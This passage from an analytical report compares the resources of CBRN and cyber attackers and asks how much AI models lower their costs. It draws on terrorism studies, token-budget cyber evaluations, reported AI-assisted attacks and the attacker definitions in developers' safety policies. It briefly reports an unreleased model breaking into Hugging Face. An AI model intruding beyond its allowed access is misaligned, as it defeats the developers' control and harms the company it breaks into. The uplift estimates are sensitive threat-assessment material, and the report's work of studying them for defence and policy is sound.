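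The true costs were somewhat higher, because Oftedal leaves out food and housing and, if the police stopped a plot, counts only what the cell had spent by then. Many cells also used training camps that larger networks had paid for. Individual estimates can also be badly wrong. An early estimate put the cost of the 2004 Madrid train bombings at about $10,000, but Spanish officials later concluded it was over $60,000. Even a sixfold error in every case would leave these cells' costs far below Aum's.

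A few of the 40 cells showed interest in CBRN weapons. In 2003 one attacker or group posted ten letters containing small amounts of toxic chemicals. The letters probably cost less than $100 in total and did not cause mass casualties. Dhiren Barot, who led a British cell, planned a "dirty bomb", which uses explosives to scatter radioactive material. He budgeted £70,000 (about $128,000) for it, roughly twice the revised cost estimate for Madrid. When police arrested him in 2004, his cell had done reconnaissance for its plots but had not bought any bomb-making materials.

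### How long attackers plan

Zhang's time tiers are based on *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues, 2021), which covers plots in the United States between 1980 and 2016. In that study, the middle half of attackers planned for about 21 to 285 days, not the 20 to 95 days in Zhang's summary. A typical plot took a little over three months.

Zhang misreports two other figures. In the original, one in five preparatory acts, such as buying materials or scouting a target, took place in the last ten days before the attack. Zhang gives this as one in five attackers planning for ten days or less, but someone who plans for a year may still do much of the work just before the attack. The 272 plots with usable dates come from a total of 563, not the 1,360 that Zhang gives, which is the number of court cases. The dates therefore cover nearly half of the known plots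 rather than a fifth.

Even the corrected figures probably understate how long attackers plan, because the count starts with the first preparatory act that researchers could identify. START (2016), a US terrorism research centre, explains this in an earlier brief on the same data. In *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, Kaplan (2012) used statistical methods to allow for gaps in the evidence and estimated that plots lasted 270 days on average, with 95% lasting between 33 and 750 days.

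More sophisticated plots took longer. Among the plots that Smith and colleagues rated most sophisticated, 72% took more than 95 days, compared with 29% of the least sophisticated. The top category includes aircraft and projectile weapons as well as biological weapons, so these figures don't show how long a biological attack takes. They suggest that an assessor should allow at least several months for a CBRN attack.

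Longer plots were also less successful. Attackers who planned for 20 days or less succeeded, at least partly, 76% of the time, while those who took longer succeeded slightly less than half the time. Part of the reason is that simple attacks are quick to plan and easy to carry out, but a long plot also gives the police more chances to discover it. If those extra chances explain much of the difference, an AI model that shortened the preparation for a complicated attack would help the attacker avoid arrest as well as save time.

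### The tacit-knowledge argument

Aum had plenty of money but failed to develop effective biological weapons, which suggests that money is not the main obstacle. A common explanation is that it lacked tacit knowledge. Zhang cites two main sources for this view. Revill and Jefferson (2013) analysed the kinds of tacit knowledge involved in biological weapons, and Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) argued that a lack of it has held back weapons programmes.

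Revill and Jefferson used the sociologist Harry Collins's distinction between three kinds of tacit knowledge. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so, perhaps because experts think it too obvious to mention. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, like the ability to ride a bicycle, and comes only with practice. "Communal" knowledge belongs to a group whose members have learnt to work together. An attacker can't get somatic or communal knowledge from a textbook.

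Ouagrham-Gormley separates novices from "sub-experts", who have advanced theoretical knowledge but no practical experience of weapons development, and from experts, who have both. Aum's lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, seems to have been a sub-expert. He had studied virology as a graduate student, but the cult was trying to work with bacteria. Ivins would have been much closer to an expert. His expertise and his access to a government laboratory would help explain why he succeeded where Aum failed despite its wealth.

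Organisation matters as well as individual skill. A secretive group can't easily ask outsiders for advice, and members who fear their leaders may hide their mistakes. In 1990 Aum released a toxin that did nothing. This suggests that nobody had properly checked whether it worked or that nobody had dared to report the result, and more money would not have fixed either problem.

Education can fail to make up for a lack of practice even with conventional weapons. In June 2007 a junior doctor and an engineer tried to set off two car bombs in London, but neither exploded. They had spent about $15,000, and the first known purchase for the plot was more than four months earlier, according to Oftedal. The next day they drove a third vehicle into Glasgow airport, where it caught fire but did not explode. The only person who died was one of the attackers. This is only one case, but it is a reason not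 to treat a degree as a measure of practical skill.

Other possible explanations for Aum's failure weaken the tacit-knowledge argument. The cult may have made bad choices, such as starting with bacteria that were unlikely to hurt anyone. A well-informed adviser could point out a mistake like that in a sentence, but could not correct clumsy laboratory work so easily. The more Aum's failure came from bad choices, the less it reassures us about attackers with a good adviser.

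### Can attackers now get around the barrier?

Critics of the tacit-knowledge argument reply that an attacker today needs less practice than Aum did. Companies make genetic material to order, at prices far below those of the 1990s, and contract laboratories carry out experiments for customers, so an attacker may be able to buy the result of a difficult step without learning to do it. Facilities are also easier to get. Aum built its own laboratories, whereas Zhang estimates that space in a shared commercial laboratory costs less than $50,000.

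Each supplier an attacker buys help from is a potential witness, and some check their customers and orders. The attacker also has to know what to ask for, recognise a bad result and make the different parts work together. Outsourcing reduces the laboratory skill an attacker needs but requires more planning, deception and money, so it would help a well-funded group more than someone with a few thousand dollars.

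AI models could help with some of what remains. In 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to Zhang. The best models in the comparison scored within five points of an estimate of human expert performance, and newer models are probably better.

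I would not read too much into the phrase "tacit knowledge" in the name of such a test, because written answers can only contain what people can put into words. The scores are therefore good evidence that models have weak tacit knowledge, but little evidence about somatic or communal knowledge. This may partly explain why novices with access to mid-2025 models did not do significantly better at laboratory tasks in the randomised trial that Chan and colleagues describe.

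A model can't do an attacker's laboratory work, but it could probably help them learn faster by looking at a failed experiment and suggesting what went wrong. This would be most useful to someone with a laboratory, some training and months to practise. Aum had all of these and kept failing for years. An attacker with two weeks and a kitchen would gain much less.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the barrier is knowledge that a good adviser could explain. If most of it is, the historical record understates the danger that sub-experts now pose, but the record is still a fairly good guide if the barrier is mostly physical practice and teamwork. Aum's history doesn't show which is true, because the cult lacked both good advice and practice.

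### Why material matters most for nuclear and radiological weapons

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large industrial facilities can produce. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost the United States about $2 billion at the time. More than 80% of this was spent on producing the material, and about 4% went to the laboratory that designed the bombs, even though nobody had designed such a weapon before.

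The calculation from the first section shows what this means for uplift. Suppose that a model raises someone's chance of a sound plan from 0.2 to 0.8 and their chance of successful technical work from 0.1 to 0.2, but that they have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the material:

Without the model: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00002

With the model: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.00016

The model makes success eight times as likely, but raises the chance only from 2 in 100,000 to 16 in 100,000. Without the model, but with a 1 in 2 chance of getting the material, the same person would have a 1 in 100 chance of success. These numbers are invented, but they show why governments concentrate on guarding the material.

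Aum also wanted nuclear weapons, as Nehorayoff and colleagues describe. It looked for uranium on a sheep station in Western Australia but never came close to having a bomb. It could afford a chemical weapons programme, but not nearly the industry that a nuclear weapon requires.

Radiological weapons are easier, because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources, but access to material still matters more than knowledge. In 1987, scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took apart a radiotherapy machine that a clinic had abandoned, without understanding what was inside. They accidentally contaminated about 250 people, four of whom died. Barot, by contrast, had a plan and a budget but no radioactive material.

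The best-known radiological murder also depended on unusual access to material. In 2006, two men in London poisoned Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer, with polonium, a rare radioactive element. A British public inquiry concluded that they were probably acting for Russia's security service. An ordinary criminal would have found polonium very hard to get, however much they knew about it.

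AI could still make some difference by helping an attacker deceive a supplier or plan a theft. A test of a model's knowledge of nuclear physics would not measure this kind of help.

### How much can so few cases tell us?

Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts of Aum's kind, the cult's own programme and the 2001 letters. If we treat these as two attempts with one success, the standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to about 99%, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how often such attempts succeed. Still, Aum's failure shows that money and determination are not always enough, and the letters show, if the FBI is right, that one person can succeed alone.

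We also don't know how many attempts there have been. Nobody noticed Aum's release in 1990, and officials mistook the Rajneeshees' attack for an accident. If other attacks failed unnoticed, the true success rate is lower than the known cases suggest. Governments may also keep some plots secret, including ones that were close to succeeding when police intervened. Smith and colleagues' data on conventional terrorism have a related problem, because they come from federal prosecutions and so omit attackers whom nobody identified.

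The hardest thing to establish is why so few people have tried. Perhaps most terrorists couldn't make these weapons, or perhaps many never seriously considered it because guns and explosives were cheaper, more familiar and good enough for their purposes. Others may have feared their own supporters' reaction or poisoning themselves. The low spending in Oftedal's sample fits all of these explanations, so a cell's choice to spend $5,000 on a conventional attack is only weak evidence of what it could have done.

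This matters for AI because the explanations lead to different predictions. If terrorists lacked ability, a model would increase the danger only by giving them the skills they lacked. If the apparent difficulty put them off, the main danger would be that a model encouraged more of them to try. Aum is a worrying example because it kept pursuing mass murder despite years of failure with biological weapons, and eventually found a weapon that worked.

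## What resources do cyber attackers have, and how does AI change them?

Cyber attackers range from teenagers working alone to state agencies with thousands of staff, and many already use AI. They attack every day, so researchers know far more about them than about people who seek CBRN weapons.

### From lone hackers to state agencies

In 2022 a British teenager, Arion Kurtaj, hacked Rockstar Games, which makes the Grand Theft Auto series, while on bail in a hotel. The police had taken his laptop, so he used a mobile phone, the hotel television and a cheap streaming device. Rockstar told the court that recovering from the attack cost it $5 million. Kurtaj had very little equipment, but he was skilled and had practised with a hacking group called Lapsus$.

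Ransomware groups can resemble medium-sized companies. Someone leaked the internal chats of Conti, a Russian-speaking group, after it backed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The journalist Brian Krebs found from the chats that Conti had between 65 and just over 100 salaried staff, many of them on $1,000 to $2,000 a month. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated that Conti took at least $180 million from victims in 2021. A hundred people on $2,000 a month would cost $2.4 million a year, a little over 1% of that income. Leaders and hackers on commission earned much more, but basic wages can't have limited how many people Conti hired. The chats describe constant staff turnover, so Conti seems to have been shorter of reliable workers than of money.

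Conti had the headcount of an OC4 operation on RAND's scale, but it spread those people across many victims and lacked the kind of state backing RAND describes. State agencies are larger still. The US military's Cyber Mission Force has about 6,000 people, some of whom defend networks, and South Korean officials estimated in 2024 that North Korea had about 8,400 people in its cyber units. Governments rarely publish the cost of a single operation, so RAND's budget of up to $10 million for OC4 rests on expert judgement. Some state hackers also bring in money. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, enough to pay for 150 OC4 operations at $10 million each.

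### Why cyberattacks are different from CBRN attacks

Someone who wants to break into a company's network needs a computer and an internet connection, but no controlled materials such as pathogens or uranium. The chance of getting the materials, in the calculation from the first section, is therefore close to 1. The attacker's other needs are mostly knowledge and labour at a keyboard, which AI can supply. The attacker can also copy a working tool for free and use it on thousands of targets.

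Failure costs a cyber attacker much less, too. Aum Shinrikyo spent years on biological weapons that didn't work, while a criminal who fails to break into one company can try another the same afternoon. Criminals who succeed get paid, and can spend the money on further attacks. For them, an attempt is worth making if:

chance of success × payment > cost of the attempt

If AI makes attacks cheaper to attempt, criminals could attempt many more of them, even if each were no more likely to succeed. As an invented example, suppose each attempt gives a criminal a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning a $100,000 ransom, or $100 on average. If an attempt takes a skilled person a day and costs $500, the criminal loses money. If a model does the work for $10, the criminal makes money and can afford to attack thousands of companies.

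Irregular's *Offense at Scale* applies this reasoning to real companies. A software firm with 50 staff currently faces little risk from expert hackers, because they are few and have more valuable targets. Irregular calls this "attacker scarcity" and expects AI to reduce it. Irregular sells security testing, so it benefits if companies believe this prediction. The article gives no cost figures to support it, but government-funded tests now provide some.

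The formula fits spies less well because their employers pay them whether or not an attempt succeeds, and because a failed attempt that alerts the target can ruin months of work.

### Which stage of an attack costs the most?

Google DeepMind has proposed measuring a model's danger by how much it lowers the cost of an attack (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*). The paper suggests that an assessor could track the price of a basket of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods. The researchers chose seven types of attack, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. An assessor would then find the most expensive stages of these attacks, test a model on tasks from those stages and estimate how much it would save an attacker.

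To find the expensive stages, ten security experts at Google estimated the resources needed to repeat 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the WannaCry ransomware. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of average skill would do the work without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues priced this labour at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

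| Stage | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing malicious software and other tools ("weaponisation") | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Studying the target (reconnaissance) | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Carrying out the final aim, such as stealing data | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivering the tools to the target | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
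| Controlling the affected systems | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installing software that maintains access | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The $525,000 figure is misleading because it falls to $16,500 without SolarWinds, a huge espionage campaign that the United States blamed on Russian intelligence. Preparation was the main expense in most of the attacks.

The shares limit how much AI can save by helping with one stage:

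new cost = old cost × (1 − share of the stage × saving on the stage)

If AI made weaponisation 90% cheaper and changed nothing else, an average attack would cost about 32% less. If AI made reconnaissance 90% cheaper as well, the attack would cost roughly half as much. AI would have to greatly reduce the cost of almost every stage to make the whole attack ten times cheaper.

Rodriguez and colleagues use a heatmap without figures to show how far AI cuts the cost of each stage of an attack, so their method has not yet quantified the reduction it is meant to measure. They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 tasks, and judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. Much stronger models have since appeared.

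The dollar figures also depend heavily on the assumed salary. Five months of work costs about $206,700 at $500,000 a year, but would cost $10,000 at the upper end of Conti's ordinary wages. Few people who could do this work would accept that wage, but an assessor who takes the Google figures literally will probably still overestimate what a criminal group needs to spend.

### Buying work with tokens

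Attackers who pay for model output instead of skilled workers buy tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce. An agent uses tokens to plan, run commands, read the results and try again, so a larger token budget allows a longer attempt or more attempts.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular tested how much the token budget affects models' success on cyber tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. An increase from 5% to 30% could take a model past a developer's capability threshold.

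Even with the larger budgets, attempts were cheap. AISI's cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's cost up to $20 for most tasks and close to $100 for a few of the hardest. Since a cheap attempt may fail, Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and works 1 time in 20, the cost per success is $200.

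Longer jobs need many more tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability. With 50 million, this rose to about 14 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers up to 12 models, found that newer models perform better at large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably.

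Extra tokens help more in some fields than in others. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A hacking agent can usually check immediately whether something worked. A model advising on a laboratory experiment can't check its advice until someone does the experiment, so spending more on tokens probably helps less there.

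Tokens don't replace all skilled labour in cyber work either. When AISI had AI look for weaknesses in one of its own computing environments, a model used under £150 of tokens to find a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. The whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens. But the automated analysis of source code also produced many unimportant reports, which the institute's most experienced engineers had to sort through. This approach took more human time than any other. An attacker can often skip the sorting by trying every reported weakness, if failed attempts don't give the attack away.

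### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

AISI has also built a practice network called "The Last Ones" to test whether models can carry out an attack with many connected steps. The network has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, and the standard limit is 100 million.

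Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026 (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). A newer version did better within weeks (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The costs below come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, come from NIST. A dash means these sources give no figure.

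| Model | Weights | Attempts completed | Average steps (of 32) | Cost of a 100-million-token attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 of 10 | 16 | About $85 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 of 10 | 17 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | – | 11 | About $46 |
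| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | – | – | About $1.19 |

AISI gives no price for the models that finished. Suppose an attempt with one of them cost five times as much as with Opus 4.6, or $425, and 3 in 10 attempts succeeded. Each success would then cost about $1,400. At the Google salary that Rodriguez and colleagues use, 20 hours of an expert's time costs about $5,000, so the model would cost less than a third as much. At Conti's ordinary wage, 20 hours costs about $250, which is less than the model. A criminal group would therefore gain less from saving on wages than from no longer having to find and keep an expert.

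The network is much easier to attack than a well-run company's. The model starts with access to it, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested agents on 1,148 automatically generated networks and found that the agents were much better at breaking into the first machine than at continuing through the rest.

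Kimi K3's single success matters because attackers can run an open-weight model where no developer can monitor them. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore have roughly that long to prepare.

### How much skill does the user still need?

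Two RAND studies reached very different results, although the second began only months after the first. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use 2025 AI models as chatbots. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the measured uplift was not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. The novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that the models helped them more with starting than with continuing. Half the people with AI had a model refuse at least one request.

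In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models write and run programs. With models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The earlier participants had been allowed eight hours. The researchers used simple instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

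The second study used newer models, which did the work themselves instead of advising a person. It had no novices, so it doesn't directly measure what a novice would achieve. But a user who hands over the whole task has fewer chances to misunderstand advice, which was a problem for the biology novices who did worse than the models alone. For simple attacks, an assessor should probably now assume that an unskilled attacker performs about as well as the agent.

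### Who has used AI, and what did it replace?

In August 2025, Anthropic described two criminals who used Claude to meet very different needs. One used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped this person break into networks, choose which data to take and decide how much to demand, work that would previously have taken a team. The other sold ransomware kits for $400 to $1,200, using Claude mainly as a substitute for technical skill, and seemed unable to build the difficult parts without it.

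In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. State sponsors can already hire experts, so Claude probably helped the group mainly by letting it attack more targets at once. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

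A year later, Google reported an operation in which AI found and exploited flaws without a person involved. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google discovered a server running a system that turned newly released software patches into working attacks and launched them. The server also held data stolen from victims and, according to Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, scripts for exploring a victim's network and keeping access to it. Somebody still had to build and pay for the system, and its apparent focus on French media, entertainment and education websites suggests that a person chose the targets.

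Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026). The published evidence includes comments in Russian in one of the server's files. These are some evidence of the operators' language but little evidence of their headcount, money or links to a government. Investigators can no longer work out an attacker's resources from the quality of the attack, as discussed in the second section.

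Other attackers use free tools that companies designed for testing their own security. The FBI warned in November 2026 that attackers had been using one of these, ARTEX, since at least August. It said the tool lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack several targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). The security company TrendAI found a separate operation that had used 44 AI agents to check at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan, for weaknesses during a short period in October. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that the operation produced a separate report on each organisation, all in the same format, which is routine work that a criminal group might once have given to junior staff.

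Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure.

Attackers don't necessarily pay for the tokens they use. In 2026 Google's security company Mandiant handled several cases where intruders broke into a victim's cloud account and used the victim's AI models. Help Net Security reports that some victims were billed more than $100,000 in a day, and that the worst cases reached $1 million. At AISI's average of $10 an attempt, $100,000 would pay for 10,000 attempts. Thieves also resell this access, so a profile that bases an attacker's token budget on their own savings may set it far too low.

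### Do adoption, profit and practical limits hold attackers back?

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that a model's ability to do something harmful is a poor guide to whether attackers will use the model for it. Risk also depends on how often attackers choose the model and how much damage they do with it. They will adopt AI if it saves them money, lets them attack more targets, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection. Even then, AI won't make much difference if something else limits their attacks.

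The main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and could write convincing emails almost for free, but the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group recorded a sudden fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Writing the emails was apparently not what limited the criminals. Some may not even want convincing emails, since an obviously suspicious one puts off careful people and leaves the most gullible to reply.

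This argument is compatible with the cost-based method. If writing emails is 5% of the cost of a phishing campaign, free emails can save at most 5%. Both approaches give an assessor reason to look for the expensive step and not to treat a high test score as proof of danger. They differ mainly over how soon attackers will use what models can do.

The evidence from 2026 supports earlier worries about attackers adopting AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 27 reported AI-assisted attacks from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. The share of cases in which AI carried out some of the attack itself, instead of only helping a person, rose from zero in 2024 to 16% in 2025 and 45% in 2026. The database counts published reports, so growing interest from journalists and security companies could explain part of the increase in cases. Only 57 of its 289 cases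 were reported by two or more independent publishers. But extra publicity alone would not easily explain the change in how attackers use AI.

Google's data also suggest that AI is helping with the expensive preparation stage. Attacks on zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists) reached 22 in August 2026, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025. One month is weak evidence, and attackers could have found some of these flaws without AI. AI also produces many supposed attack programs that don't work. Hundreds of them appeared online after patches for two flaws came out in October.

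None of these sources shows whether criminals who use AI earn more, or whether the extra attacks mostly fail. Victims' losses and ransom payments would be a better test of this than the number of incidents, but companies often keep their losses and payments secret.

AI's help to attackers still has practical limits. Nicholas Butts, a Microsoft policy director quoted by NDTV, says attackers still rely on old, well-known flaws and use AI mainly to work faster and at larger scale once they are inside. He thinks state hackers' experiments with AI remain far behind what the best human hackers can do. Google also found that automated tools "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch.

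The risk that an AI agent will be noticed matters more to some attackers than to others. A ransomware gang can accept being noticed if it locks the files before anyone responds, and if it fails it can move on to another victim. A spy who wants to read a particular ministry's emails for two years has to stay hidden and can't switch to another target. Today's agents therefore give the most help to criminals who attack many weakly defended targets, while a state unit still needs its own experts for its most important operations. Google expects the tools to become stealthier as the models improve, which would make them more useful to spies.

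## Which attackers do developers and governments plan for?

Most developers of advanced AI plan for someone with a basic technical education who wants a known chemical or biological weapon, and several also plan for experts or well-funded teams. They agree much less about cyberattacks, and some describe what a model can do without mentioning who might be using it. Laws and official guidance mostly leave developers to choose which attacker to plan for.

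### The attackers in seven safety policies

Many AI companies publish a safety policy that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In April 2026, Zhang surveyed the policies of twelve companies and copied out every description of an attacker. The table below covers seven of these companies. The wording for Anthropic comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, and the wording for OpenAI from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The rest, for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic (a start-up that builds AI for programmers), comes from Zhang's survey.

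| Developer | Date of policy | CBRN attackers | Cyber attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Known weapons: "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". Novel weapons: "a well-resourced team" | None (no cyber threshold) |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Known weapons: a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background. Novel weapons: "an expert" | None in the thresholds; "unilateral actors" in the description of the risk |
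| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Meta | April 2026 | From "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" to "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | None; compares the model with "human expert teams" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | A "medium-skilled" actor, for example with a science education; "an existing expert" with PhD-level education | From "a low-skilled actor" to "a well-resourced and expert actor" |
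| Amazon | February 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | "a moderately skilled actor", for example with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Magic | July 2024 | A "non-expert malicious actor or an expert" | A "malicious expert actor"; a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power |

Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia also have safety policies but do not describe an attacker for either kind of harm. Zhang adds that DeepSeek, MiniMax and other major developers of open-weight models mostly haven't published descriptions of attackers, although they can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

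OpenAI may soon replace the wording in the table. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI said it was doing this because Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber and because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI has kept using the existing ratings in the meantime. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical in September, and CNA reports that the company gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating in November. OpenAI's other announcements give little sign of which attackers the new framework will name. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a training run is safe. In November, *Managing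 frontier AI risk* (2026) described tighter isolation and monitoring of models during training. These measures deal mainly with models that misbehave, not with people who misuse them.

### Differences behind similar labels

Developers usually describe CBRN attackers by education or skill, and rarely by money, equipment or time. Their descriptions of education also differ. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate STEM degree, so a civil engineer would qualify. OpenAI's novice must have a relevant background, which a civil engineer probably lacks for a biological attack. Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" could be almost anybody, including a chemistry professor who has never worked with bacteria.

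A civil engineer needs more help with biology than a biology graduate does. Two developers whose policies assume attackers with different backgrounds could therefore test the same model and correctly reach different conclusions about whether it had crossed a threshold.

OpenAI and Anthropic also measure a model's help from different starting points. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. For novel weapons, Anthropic uses a baseline of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose someone's chance of success is 1% with the tools of 2021, 3% with a model from 2023, and 8% with a new model. The uplift is then 7 percentage points by OpenAI's baseline and 5 by Anthropic's.

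Comparing each new model with either fixed date is better than comparing it with the previous model. If each release added 2 points, none would look alarming on its own, but five would add 10 points.

The amount of harm matters too, because causing more harm takes a more capable attacker. OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on Tokyo would count only if thousands of the people it injured were gravely hurt. OpenAI is in effect planning for a novice who, with a model's help, could do more harm than that wealthy cult did.

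Although developers often write "CBRN", most of their detailed thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's current policy has no nuclear or radiological threshold. OpenAI treats both as a research category, which means it studies them but has not set a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives two reasons: much of the necessary nuclear knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. These are good reasons to treat nuclear weapons differently, but weaker ones for radiological weapons, since hospitals and ordinary companies keep radioactive sources.

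### How Anthropic redefined its advanced attacker

Anthropic described the attacker in its threshold for advanced weapons in three different ways within 14 months. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Zhang quotes the new example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", from the April edition, but that edition's changelog lists no change to this threshold. Anthropic changed the threshold again in May 2026 and kept the May wording in July.

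| | March 2025 | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | CBRN | Novel chemical or biological | Novel chemical or biological |
| Attacker | "moderately resourced state programs" | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "a well-resourced team", for example with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Help | Substantially improves their ability to develop weapons | Significantly helps them make and use a weapon | Replaces one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds |
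| Severity | Not stated | Damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The May text is clearer than the two earlier ones because it gives a rough budget, a level of education and a baseline year, and explains what the model has to do for the team. It may also have raised the level of ability a model needs to cross the threshold, depending on which part of the text changed.

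The change in resources between February and May probably slightly reduced how much the model has to supply, because a team with more money can buy more equipment and staff. But Anthropic had never said how much money "moderately resourced" meant. A budget of a few million dollars falls in Zhang's "High" tier and within RAND's OC4, yet it would be small for a state weapons programme. A team with that budget might have counted as moderately resourced in February and well-resourced in May.

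The February change from a state programme to a team is harder to classify. A state can provide laboratories, staff and legal protection, so a model needs to add less to make a weapon possible. But a state that already has experts may gain little from a model, so the model is less likely to count as a substantial help.

The requirement about help became stricter. In February, a model only had to help an expert-backed team significantly, and saving the team a year of work would surely have met that standard. Since May, the model has to enable the team to complete the whole project, from design to deployment, without recruiting the leading specialist the team would otherwise need. The requirement about severity became looser and now covers weapons as harmful as COVID-19, which it previously excluded.

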